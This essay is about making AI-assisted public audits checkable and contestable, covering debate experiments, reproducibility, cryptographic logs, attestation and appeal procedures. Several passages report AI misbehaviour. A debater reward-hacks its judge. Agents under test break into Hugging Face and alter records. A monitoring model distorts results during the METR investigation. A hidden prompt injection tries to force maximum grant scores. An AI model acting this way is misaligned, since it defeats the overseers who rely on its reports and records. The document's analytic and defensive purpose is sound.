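All of this is theoretical, and the paper does not test whether people can judge such a debate. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the present co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

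### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early experiments with debate. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but other 2024 work found no consistent benefit without that advantage. A citizen who could open the records but never will is probably more like the judge who could not read the text.

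Newer studies also test whether debate can correct people who start with a wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged factual claims before and after an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Participants could question the models, which could cite reference sources.

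Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

| Share of correct judgements | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
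|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped judges but a single adviser did not. In Rahman's study, when judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent of their final answers were right.

In Carro's study, the debate corrected many mistaken people and accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, but the group did not clearly do better than chance. Participants gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. They were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have produced about 46 right answers, and 53 is within the range that luck could produce.

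After the debates, the answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but people were that confident in only about a quarter of their answers. Combining the separate votes of small groups, with more weight for confident members, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting groups discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. A panel of citizens might therefore judge more accurately by voting separately than by talking until they agree, but there were few groups and the questions were not about public spending.

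### Where debate failed to help

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style can outweigh the substance of the argument. AI systems debated who was guilty in short detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an early framing of the case. These styles moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debater's style may have less effect.

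Speaking order, which the study was not designed to test, had a larger effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. If roughly equal numbers saw each order, about 52 per cent were right overall, hardly better than guessing. An audit normally puts the accusation first and the agency's reply second, so a publisher who wants a fair hearing could show half the readers the reply first.

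Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Only 30 per cent correctly identified the manipulative side, and those who did were less likely to choose it. These are associations, so they do not prove that telling people to look at the evidence would help.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared people helped by a chatbot with the chatbot alone. The 192 participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question the chatbot and knew that it was usually right. They answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, but would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the chatbot's original answers. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like the two-sided explanations in the exam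 experiment. This made no significant difference overall, though it helped on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. The chatbot was a 2023 model, and a better one would be even harder to improve on.

Debate experiments usually give the judge two answers that are equally likely to be right, whereas most findings in a good audit are right. The figures from the exam experiment suggested that when a tool is mostly reliable, objections make readers doubt more correct findings than wrong ones. Debates would probably have the same drawback, so it seems wiser to debate only findings that are already in doubt, for example because a second audit disagreed, than to debate every line of a report.

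### Letting an AI be the judge

Very few citizens will sit through a debate about a maintenance contract, but a third AI could judge it for them. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges, with mixed results. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned correct views more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they abandoned wrong views more often.

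*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A judge from the same model family as the auditor may therefore approve the auditor's bad reasoning.

A debater can also learn to manipulate the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained one model to win an AI judge's approval for its answers. Without an opponent, the model started to write things like "the judge is convinced", and the judge largely repeated the model's reasoning. Adding an opponent reduced this. Letting the first model reply helped further when the judge was weak, but made no difference with the ordinary judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did best of four methods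 of supervising a stronger system, although every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

### True evidence and false conclusions

Second audits, critics and debates all assume that the records are a fair selection. In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that a selection of statements can mislead AI agents even if every statement is true. They gave agents selected, accurate statements about news events and asked whether these supported a rumour that the statements did not establish. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65 per cent of the time.

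The agents supplied the missing connection themselves. In an audit, the records might show that a supplier met a minister in March and won a contract in April. Both facts could be correct even if the meeting had nothing to do with the contract. A reader who checks each citation would find no error.

The models still accepted more than half of the rumours both when five agents voted and when another AI reviewed the original statements together with the agents' reports. All of them worked from the same selection of statements, so their agreement added no new evidence.

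Hu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which checks whether any single statement, if accurate, would directly establish the claim. Giving the agents the result of this check made their decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model and setting. But the check is strict, and found direct support for only 39 per cent of the comparison claims that were not rumours. Many sound audit findings would also fail it because they combine several records. A reader can still ask which document establishes the connection between the facts, and not just the facts themselves.

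## Audits that outsiders can rerun

Hu's agents could judge only the statements that somebody had picked for them, and most readers of an audit are in the same position. A reproducible audit includes enough of its records, instructions and software for outsiders to rerun it, so they no longer depend on the auditor's selection. Few citizens will rerun one, but a rival newspaper, an aggrieved supplier or a curious student can do it for them, much as the few people who watch officials roll dice protect an election for everyone else.

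### What the auditor has to publish

Outsiders need eight things.

| Item | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Records, with a count of how many exist in all | Look for documents that the audit left out |
| Criteria | Judge whether they fit the purpose, or apply their own |
| Prompts | See how the auditor turned the criteria into instructions |
| Code | Find cut-offs, filters and faulty sums |
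| Exact model version | Put the same questions to the same system |
| Settings | Match the randomness and the length limits |
| Full outputs | Look for patterns, such as a thousand identical values |
| Human corrections | Tell the tool's verdicts from those a person changed |

Publishing only some of these items limits what outsiders can find. The published Veterans Affairs (VA) prompt, for example, showed the rules but none of the verdicts. If an auditor can publish only two items, the records and the full outputs are probably the best choice. Anyone can then search the records for every quotation and add up the totals again without using AI. The outputs take up little space. Two 100-word answers for each of the VA's 76,000 contracts would be about 15 million words, or roughly 90 megabytes.

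Auditors are most likely to forget to include the human corrections. If an outsider reruns the audit and gets a different verdict on one contract, she needs to know whether the model gave a different answer or an editor overruled it. The outputs should also include abandoned runs, so that nobody can publish only the verdict they liked.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

An outsider with all eight items may still get a different answer, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and the software normally draws a word at random according to those probabilities. If the model puts 55 per cent on "wasteful" and 45 per cent on "not wasteful", two runs will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5 per cent of the time. If it puts 98 per cent on one of them, two runs will disagree about 4 per cent of the time. So the verdicts that change between runs are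 mostly those where the two probabilities were close.

The "temperature" setting controls how randomly the software chooses each word. At zero it always takes the most likely word, which removes most of the variation but not all of it. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. At ordinary precision, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Commercial services process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. An audit can therefore come out differently when more people are using the service.

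Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They put one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 words or word fragments were the same in every answer, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they diverged further after that. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, but the system ran more slowly.

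Losing the model is a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its service for developers that July, so outsiders would have had less than five months to rerun an audit that used it through that service. A company can also update a model without changing its name. Once the original version is unavailable, outsiders can only rerun the audit with a different model, and if the verdicts differ, they cannot tell which one is wrong. Anyone can download and keep a copy of an open-weight model, so a public body whose verdicts have official force has a good reason to prefer one, even if it is slightly less accurate.

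Most people would say a new run had reproduced the published audit if it gave the same verdict on 1,960 of 2,000 contracts and the totals were close, even if the wording differed. The auditor can run the audit twice before publication and report how many verdicts changed, so outsiders know how much disagreement to expect.

### Forty runs instead of one

Rerunning an audit in exactly the same way does not show how much its verdict depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams of human analysts used the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

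An auditor could publish a similar test as a robustness report. Suppose the audit's verdict is that a contract is "wasteful". The auditor writes eight versions of the prompt, varying the wording of the question or the order of the documents. She picks five models from different companies, which makes 40 combinations, and publishes the list before running any of them. Then she reports how many of the 40 results differ from the published verdict, for example 7.

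She should also show where the disagreements occur. The two invented contracts below have the same total, and each model's column shows how many of its eight runs disagreed.

| Contract | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 of 40 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 40 |

The maintenance contract looks like a fairly close call, because small changes of wording sometimes change any model's verdict. On the training contract, Model C almost always rejects a verdict that the other four always accept. It may be interpreting the criteria differently, as GPT-5.2 did when it flagged far more shortcuts than the other models. To judge which side is right, a reader should start with Model C's reasons. The auditor should also repeat the published combination about ten times, since chance alone may explain some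 of the seven disagreements.

A result of 7 of 40 does not mean that the verdict has a 17.5 per cent chance of being wrong, because the combinations are not a random sample and models share mistakes. All 40 would have accepted the incomplete total in the Apertura feed, so a verdict can be badly wrong even with a score of 0 of 40. The report shows how fragile a verdict is, and it is most useful when the verdict is very fragile.

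An auditor could rig the report by choosing 40 combinations that are nearly alike, so critics should be able to nominate some of them. Critics could cheat too, by nominating prompts that change the question. In Delaware, for example, switching between the literal and the fair-picture reading of "accurately represents" could change the verdict under every model. The two readings are separate criteria and need separate audits, so this change would not make the verdict fragile.

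The test costs little for a single document. A 79-page report has perhaps 53,000 tokens, the word fragments companies charge by, so 40 runs would cost about $6 at an illustrative $3 per million tokens. For all of the VA's contracts, with two calls each and 4,000 tokens a call, 40 runs would cost around $73,000. Testing only the 2,000 flagged contracts would cost about $1,900, and adding a random sample of 2,000 contracts that the tool passed would double that. The sample is worth paying for because otherwise nobody tests the tool's decisions to leave a contract alone.

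### Logs for records that nobody may publish

Many audits cover confidential records such as tax returns, medical files or suppliers' prices. Outsiders cannot rerun these audits, but they can confirm some things about them. These checks rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one comma in a contract changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under current standards. If an agency publishes the hash of a confidential contract today and a court orders it to hand over the contract next year, the judge can confirm that the document is the same.

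A tamper-evident log records each step of the audit and ties every entry to the one before. The hash of entry *j* is

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁ ‖ *e*ⱼ),

where *e*ⱼ is the entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If somebody edits the third entry, its hash changes, so the fourth entry no longer fits and neither does anything after it.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes free software that keeps such a log. Its entries record source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and sign-offs by a person. Each entry lists the earlier ones it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a verdict back to the documents. In a test with 100,000 entries, recording took about 39 millionths of a second per entry, and checking the whole log took 1.2 seconds. At similar speeds, a log of the VA's 76,000 contracts, with four entries per contract, would take about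 12 seconds to record and 4 seconds to check. The software also detected all 2,000 test alterations, but the design guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

An agency that controls the whole file can still change an entry and recompute every later hash. To prevent this, it has to publish the latest hash at regular intervals somewhere it cannot edit, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service. Nakrani leaves this to future work. The log also depends on the agency recording entries honestly, because a false entry fits into the chain as well as a true one.

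Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, adds a digital signature to each record and proves that a forger would have to break the signature scheme or find two inputs with the same hash. All the records are the same size, so outsiders cannot guess from an entry's length that it concerns, for example, a long medical file. However, the proof covers only forgers without the signing key, and an agency that audits itself has the key and can sign false records.

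### A grant application in a sealed machine

Secure hardware deals with part of this problem because the machine, rather than the agency, signs the record. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, encrypted so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its contents. At the start, the processor hashes everything it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This kind of cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs is called attestation.

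Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the method to a science agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. If the agency publishes its prompt and scoring guide, applicants will write for the model. If it keeps them secret, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the agency followed its own guide. Bicakci's answer, a preprint from April 2026, is a design without a prototype. For one application it would work like this:

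1. When it adopts its policy, the agency signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and software, and puts it in a public log.
2. The applicant submits a file. Ordinary software hashes the file, removes hidden text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned version. It also reports anything suspicious, such as invisible text that tells the model to give the maximum score.
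3. The sealed area starts. The processor signs a hash of what it has loaded, and an independent verifier compares this with the manifest.
4. The model processes the prompt, the guide and the cleaned proposal, and returns scores, reasons and points of uncertainty.
5. Software inside the sealed area hashes this output, adds a timestamp from a trusted authority and signs the whole bundle.
6. The bundle goes into a tamper-evident log and to a human panel, which decides on the funding and records where it disagrees with the scores.

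An appeal board can then check that the processor's signature is genuine, the signed hash matches the manifest, the scores match their own hash, the agency's file matches the hash of the submission, and the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is older than the dispute. These checks would expose an official who lowered a score afterwards or an agency that used last year's guide by mistake, but not a model that misunderstands chemistry or a guide that favours famous universities. Bicakci says attestation cannot certify that a decision is good.

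The design also has weaknesses that bear more directly on its purpose. The cleaning in step 2 happens outside the sealed area, so all the signatures remain valid even if a bug deletes half of a proposal. An auditor would notice only by cleaning the original file again with the same software and comparing the hashes. None of the five checks counts how many times the agency ran the model, so an official could discard a bundle with an unwelcome score and try again. Requiring a log entry before each run would make this harder. Bicakci would also prefer an independent body to keep the manifest, because an agency that keeps it decides what counts as a correct run.

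The applicant learns only that the agency used the secret guide it had promised to use. If the agency published the guide after the funding round, anyone could check it against the hash in the manifest and judge the criteria. The agency would then need a new guide for the next round, but that seems worthwhile.

The attestation can be trusted only if the processor's key stays secret. Bicakci suggests that state-level attackers may be able to forge an attestation that ordinary attackers could not, but this may be too optimistic. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel machine with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the agency or its cloud provider has.

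Bicakci gives no figures for the cost and advises agencies to measure it on their own system. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that secure mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 10%. If that holds for grant proposals, setting up the system and finding someone independent to run the verifier will probably cost more than the extra computing.

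### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The agency first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its records and model without revealing them. Software then turns the calculation into a long list of equations. The agency computes a short proof that the committed records and model satisfy all the equations and give the published result. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the records beyond that result.

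The method is already inexpensive for totals. An agency can seal a payment *a* as *gᵃhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical system and *r* is a random number that hides *a*. Multiplying two sealed payments gives

*gᵃhʳ* × *gᵇhˢ* = *gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ*,

which is the sealed value of their sum. If the agency reveals only the total payment and the total of the random numbers, anyone can multiply the sealed values and confirm the total without seeing a single payment. The agency also has to prove that none of the payments is negative, since otherwise it could hide a large one behind a false refund.

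Proofs for language models take far more computation, because one answer involves billions of multiplications. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a call, proving two calls for each of the VA's 76,000 contracts would take one machine more than four years, or 100 machines 16 days. Agencies would often want to use much larger models. Bicakci considers the proofs too expensive for routine grant evaluation, which seems right for now, though perhaps not for one disputed verdict. Only someone who has the model's parameters can produce the proof, and for most commercial models that means the company that sells the model.

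| Method | Current cost | What it proves | Whom outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Millionths of a second per step | Nobody changed the entries after the latest hash became public | Whoever recorded the entries |
| Attestation | Probably a modest slowdown, plus setting it up | The approved program turned this input into this output | The chip maker, and whoever can open the machine |
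| Zero-knowledge proof | Almost nothing for a sum, minutes per answer for a small language model | The same as attestation, without special hardware | Whoever supplied the records |

All three would have certified the wrong total from the Apertura feed, because the program ran as stated on the data the government supplied, and nobody changed the result.

### What auditors publish in practice

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) recently used AI in an audit of energy policy. Dutch law obliges some 107,500 businesses and institutions to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also encourages energy saving through at least 17 schemes, most of them subsidies or tax breaks. The auditors wanted to know whether taxpayers were paying firms to do what the law already required. In *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026),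 they put the overlap in 2023 at between €9.5 million and €51.4 million.

The method appendix explains both figures well enough for somebody with the grant data to recalculate them. The higher figure counts all grants for measures on the official list of obligations. For example, sports clubs can get grants for insulation, and the law requires them to insulate cavity walls but not floors. The grant records do not distinguish the two, so the auditors counted both. The lower figure counts only grants to recipients that had reported to the government that the obligation applied to them, matched by company number and address. Only 44 per cent of the firms that had to report in 2023 had done so, so this figure misses some grants. It may also wrongly include others, because supervisors can exempt a firm from a measure and the minister does not know which firms have exemptions.

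The appendix does not mention AI. Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) disclosed its use in *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit*, an article in a journal for government audit offices, where they write that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap. The article appeared in the third-quarter issue, after the court had sent the report to parliament on 15 January, according to a letter from Algemene Rekenkamer (2026). It is good that they disclosed it, but people who check the figures will start with the appendix, which should have named the model, printed the instructions and reported how often a person overruled the result.

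Outsiders can check less of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a September 2026 measure of how far AI has taken over the company's own research and development. Anthropic's own models rated internal work, so outsiders have neither the records nor an independent rating. Readers also cannot guess which way the company's interests would push the estimate, because a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators. Anthropic could at least have models from two other companies rate the same sample of work, under confidentiality, and publish how often the models disagree.

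Independent investigators can learn more if the company gives them access. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, which paraphrases some of the others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that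 its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced the wording, though it stands by its findings.

The investigators tested whether they had all the records, a check few auditors make. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts of agents at work. They drew a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had exchanged and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent in the larger set. METR concludes that the agents in that set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on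 the agents' message board, though one failure in 100 is compatible with a true gap of up to 4.7 per cent. Many transcripts were missing parts or broke off early, so METR estimates that they record only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. METR also found that agents had altered some of the records.

METR had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read that much in the time, so METR had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, explain each example and rate its importance from 1 to 5. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and people missed these mistakes for some time. It was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. The model's search found one behaviour in at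 least 20 per cent of agents, while earlier searches with looser and somewhat broader criteria had found it in around 50 per cent.

METR publishes some of its search patterns and explains its methods at length, including what went wrong. Its list of early searches ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall", which an automatic log would have recorded. But outsiders cannot use the patterns without the transcripts and messages. They cannot query the main model either, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and even METR had no access to it. OpenAI, the company under investigation, is the only organisation known to have repeated any of METR's analysis.

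## Audits that can be challenged

Rerunning an audit may show that a verdict is wrong, but the auditor does not have to change it. In a contestable audit, people can appeal findings to someone with the power to correct them. They need this protection even from an auditor that seldom makes mistakes, because most payments, contracts and expense claims are in order, so even a low error rate can mean that many legitimate ones are flagged.

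### How a good auditor makes mostly false accusations

Suppose a city makes 100,000 payments a year, of which 500 are irregular. An AI system catches 90 per cent of the irregular payments and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the proper ones. It produces 450 correct flags and 2,985 false ones, so only 13 per cent of its flags are right. The system still classifies 97 per cent of all payments correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure.

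Most of the flags are false because there are 199 proper payments for every irregular one. For half of the flags to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.45 per cent of proper payments. Acting only on payments that a second, equally accurate system also flags would raise the share of correct flags to 82 per cent if the two systems' errors were unrelated, but to only 19 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

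Recipients can help because they often know things that the payment records leave out, such as that the second invoice was for a second delivery. Suppose 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged recipients reply and a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of their replies, but also wrongly clears one in ten recipients of irregular payments. That leaves 405 true flags and about 716 false ones, so 36 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. Of the 716 false flags, 597 concern recipients who never replied. An agency that treats silence as an admission would therefore punish mostly innocent people, even after a fairly good challenge procedure.

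None of this helps with the 50 irregular payments that the system missed. Nobody was accused over them, so nobody will complain unless the procedure also accepts objections from outsiders.

### What a working challenge needs

| Part of the procedure | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Notice of the finding and the reasons for it | People learn of the accusation from the news, or only when the money stops |
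| Access to the evidence | They can deny the finding but cannot show where the mistake is |
| Time to answer | Only those with staff to spare reply |
| A decision-maker independent of the auditor | The auditor judges its own mistakes |
| A correction as visible as the accusation | People who saw the accusation go on believing it |
| A public record of overturned findings | Readers cannot tell how often the auditor is wrong |

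A case in Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows why notice has to include reasons. A 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities received $130,000 from Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. When a contractor began using its own secret algorithm, the sum fell to $72,000, which made it impossible for her to stay in her family home. She knew the new amount but could not argue with it, because the contractor did not disclose which factors the algorithm used or why they led to that amount. A federal court agreed that this violated her right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

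Full hearings for every disputed flag would be far too expensive. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the potential loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of error. A $2,000 hearing would pay for itself in the West Virginia case if it reduced the chance of a wrong decision by 3.5 percentage points. For a $200 expense claim, even a hearing that always exposed the error would cost ten times the amount in dispute, so small findings need a cheaper procedure.

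Audits also need to be independent of the audited party, which should not be able to rewrite them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The companies would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but would be kept from unduly influencing the conclusions. The same rule would suit public audits. For example, a supplier should be able to prove that a contract ended in May, but not to negotiate whether the audit calls the contract wasteful.

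A record of overturned findings can mislead readers if it omits how many people challenged. In the city example, successful challenges by people who were wrongly flagged would overturn 66 per cent of all flags. If only 20 per cent of them replied, the figure would be 17 per cent, and the same system would look much more accurate. The auditor should also report how many people replied, and have an independent reviewer check a random sample of the unchallenged findings.

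### Brazil's public flags

Operação Serenata de Amor, a volunteer project in Brazil, made its accusations in public. Federal deputies can reclaim work expenses up to a monthly limit that ranges from R$30,788.66 to R$44,632.46. Cuducos (2019), a co-founder, writes in *Government as a Platform* that a department of four people had to review up to 1,500 claims a day. At that maximum, each claim would get about 77 seconds of one person's time in an eight-hour day.

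In 2016 the project raised R$80,424 from 1,296 people and built a program called Rosie to search the claims, which the Chamber of Deputies publishes. Rosie looked for overpriced meals, expenses in places too far apart for one person to have visited in the time, and payments to companies owned by a deputy's relatives. It used older machine learning methods, not a language model. The group also built a website where anyone could open the details of a flagged claim, usually with an image of the receipt, and it published all its code.

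The program analysed more than 3 million receipts and found about 8,000 suspicious cases, according to *Serenata de Amor*, a case study for teachers by Moraes, Valdevino and Nascimento (2021). In January 2017 volunteers reviewed more than 3,000 of these cases and sent 629 complaints to the Chamber's ombudsman, according to Lima's *Dados Abertos Governamentais no Contexto da Ciência Cidadã*. The complaints concerned 216 deputies and about R$379,000, or roughly R$600 per complaint. If each complaint covered one case, the volunteers dropped about four out of five of the flags they reviewed, though some of those may have been correct but hard to prove.

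Politicians ignored more than 80 per cent of the complaints, according to a member of the team. If that share applies to the 629 complaints, at most about 125 got an answer. The number of complaints upheld is unknown. Lima found no documents showing how much money deputies had returned or how effective citizens' complaints had been, though one deputy repaid R$727 for 13 meals in a single day.

The official channel received few complaints about expenses and, at least recently, worked quickly. The *Relatório Anual 2023* of the Câmara dos Deputados' ombudsman counts 20 such complaints that year. The ombudsman sent them to the responsible office, which asks a deputy for repayment only after due process. In 2025 the ombudsman dealt with 98.26 per cent of complaints of all kinds within 30 days, according to the Câmara's *Relatório 2025*. That figure measures speed, so a prompt standard reply to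 a well-founded complaint would count towards it.

The group then gave the program a Twitter account. It posted each suspicion, tagged the deputy so he could explain the expense, and asked the public to help confirm or reject the suspicion. The founders chose this over the courts partly because the sums were small. The second part of the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*, which two of the project's leaders wrote, puts the cost of taking a politician to court at more than $15,000, about 80 times the average amount in a complaint at the exchange rate of early 2017.

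This challenge procedure made the evidence very easy to check, since anyone could open the receipt, but its timing was poor, because the deputy and the public learned of the suspicion at the same time. Moraes and colleagues instead report that the team contacted the deputy first, gave him a chance to reply, and sent a complaint to prosecutors only if his answer suggested corruption. The two accounts may describe different periods or types of cases. Neither account mentions anyone independent who decides whether a flag was right.

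It was sometimes unclear what made a flag correct. *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019) mentions alcohol as an expense that public money could not cover, but Moraes and colleagues point out that the rules do not expressly forbid it. A deputy flagged for claiming a beer could have challenged the flag on that ground, and only someone with authority over the rules could have answered him.

Cuducos and Córdova report that the program had tweeted 967 times by October 2019, and that deputies had cut their spending on meals by about 10 per cent since it started. The 10 per cent estimate is the group's own, and spending may have fallen for other reasons. Publicity can change behaviour without any procedure, but it would probably also lead a deputy whose expensive meal was legitimate to spend less.

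Brazil's federal auditors, by contrast, publish replies in their reports. Since 2003 they have used the national lottery to choose municipalities for inspection, typically 50 to 60 in each round, and they had made 2,194 inspections by 2011. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) describes the reports, which include the exchanges with mayors and members of the municipal chamber about the allegations. A reader therefore finds the accusation and the answer together, and doesn't have to search for a correction that may have come months later.

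### ChatGPT and the fifty states

In May 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states on an ongoing basis. States, local governments, universities and non-profit organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must submit such audits. The Associated Press reported that recipients could lose money if they do not file the audits or resolve the problems in them.

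When a reporter asked Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, about safeguards against mistakes by the tools, he replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. This is not much of a safeguard, because the VA's contract tool also made its $34 million errors by misreading existing documents. The administration had already admitted a major mistake in data used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York. But a state that receives an objection about its own audit can at least check it against the report.

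The Associated Press mentions no special procedure for contesting what the tools find. Older federal grant rules give recipients several chances to reply. Human auditors must include the views of the responsible officials in their findings, and a recipient that disagrees can give its reasons in its plan for correcting the problem. The agency must then state in writing whether it upholds the finding and why. If it moves to withhold money, it must let the recipient object, and some disputes can go to the Departmental Appeals Board, which is part of the same department but separate from the offices that award the grants.

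These rights concern the human auditor's finding and the final penalty. Between those two stages, an AI tool may wrongly report that a state has not fixed a problem. The state can write back to correct the error, but the rules do not seem to require the department to disclose that a tool raised the issue or to show its output. Without that output, the state cannot tell whether the tool misread something or an official reached a considered view. The patients and clinics that depend on the money have even less chance to challenge the error, because they are not normally parties to the dispute.

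The tool's flags are more likely to be right here than in the city example, though, because it is processing audits in which human auditors have often already reported problems. If one report in five contained an unresolved problem, and the tool caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of the other reports, 88 per cent of its flags would be right. A state should still have an easy way to reply, but the department would probably not spend most of its time on false alarms.

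### Criticising a report with only part of the evidence

METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents depended on access, and so did its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model.

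METR criticised the survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. A careful outsider could have made most of these criticisms from a summary that described the survey. Sample size alone can show how uncertain a result is. For example, if all 15 people in a sample said that a model could not do their job, as many as 18 per cent of their colleagues might still disagree.

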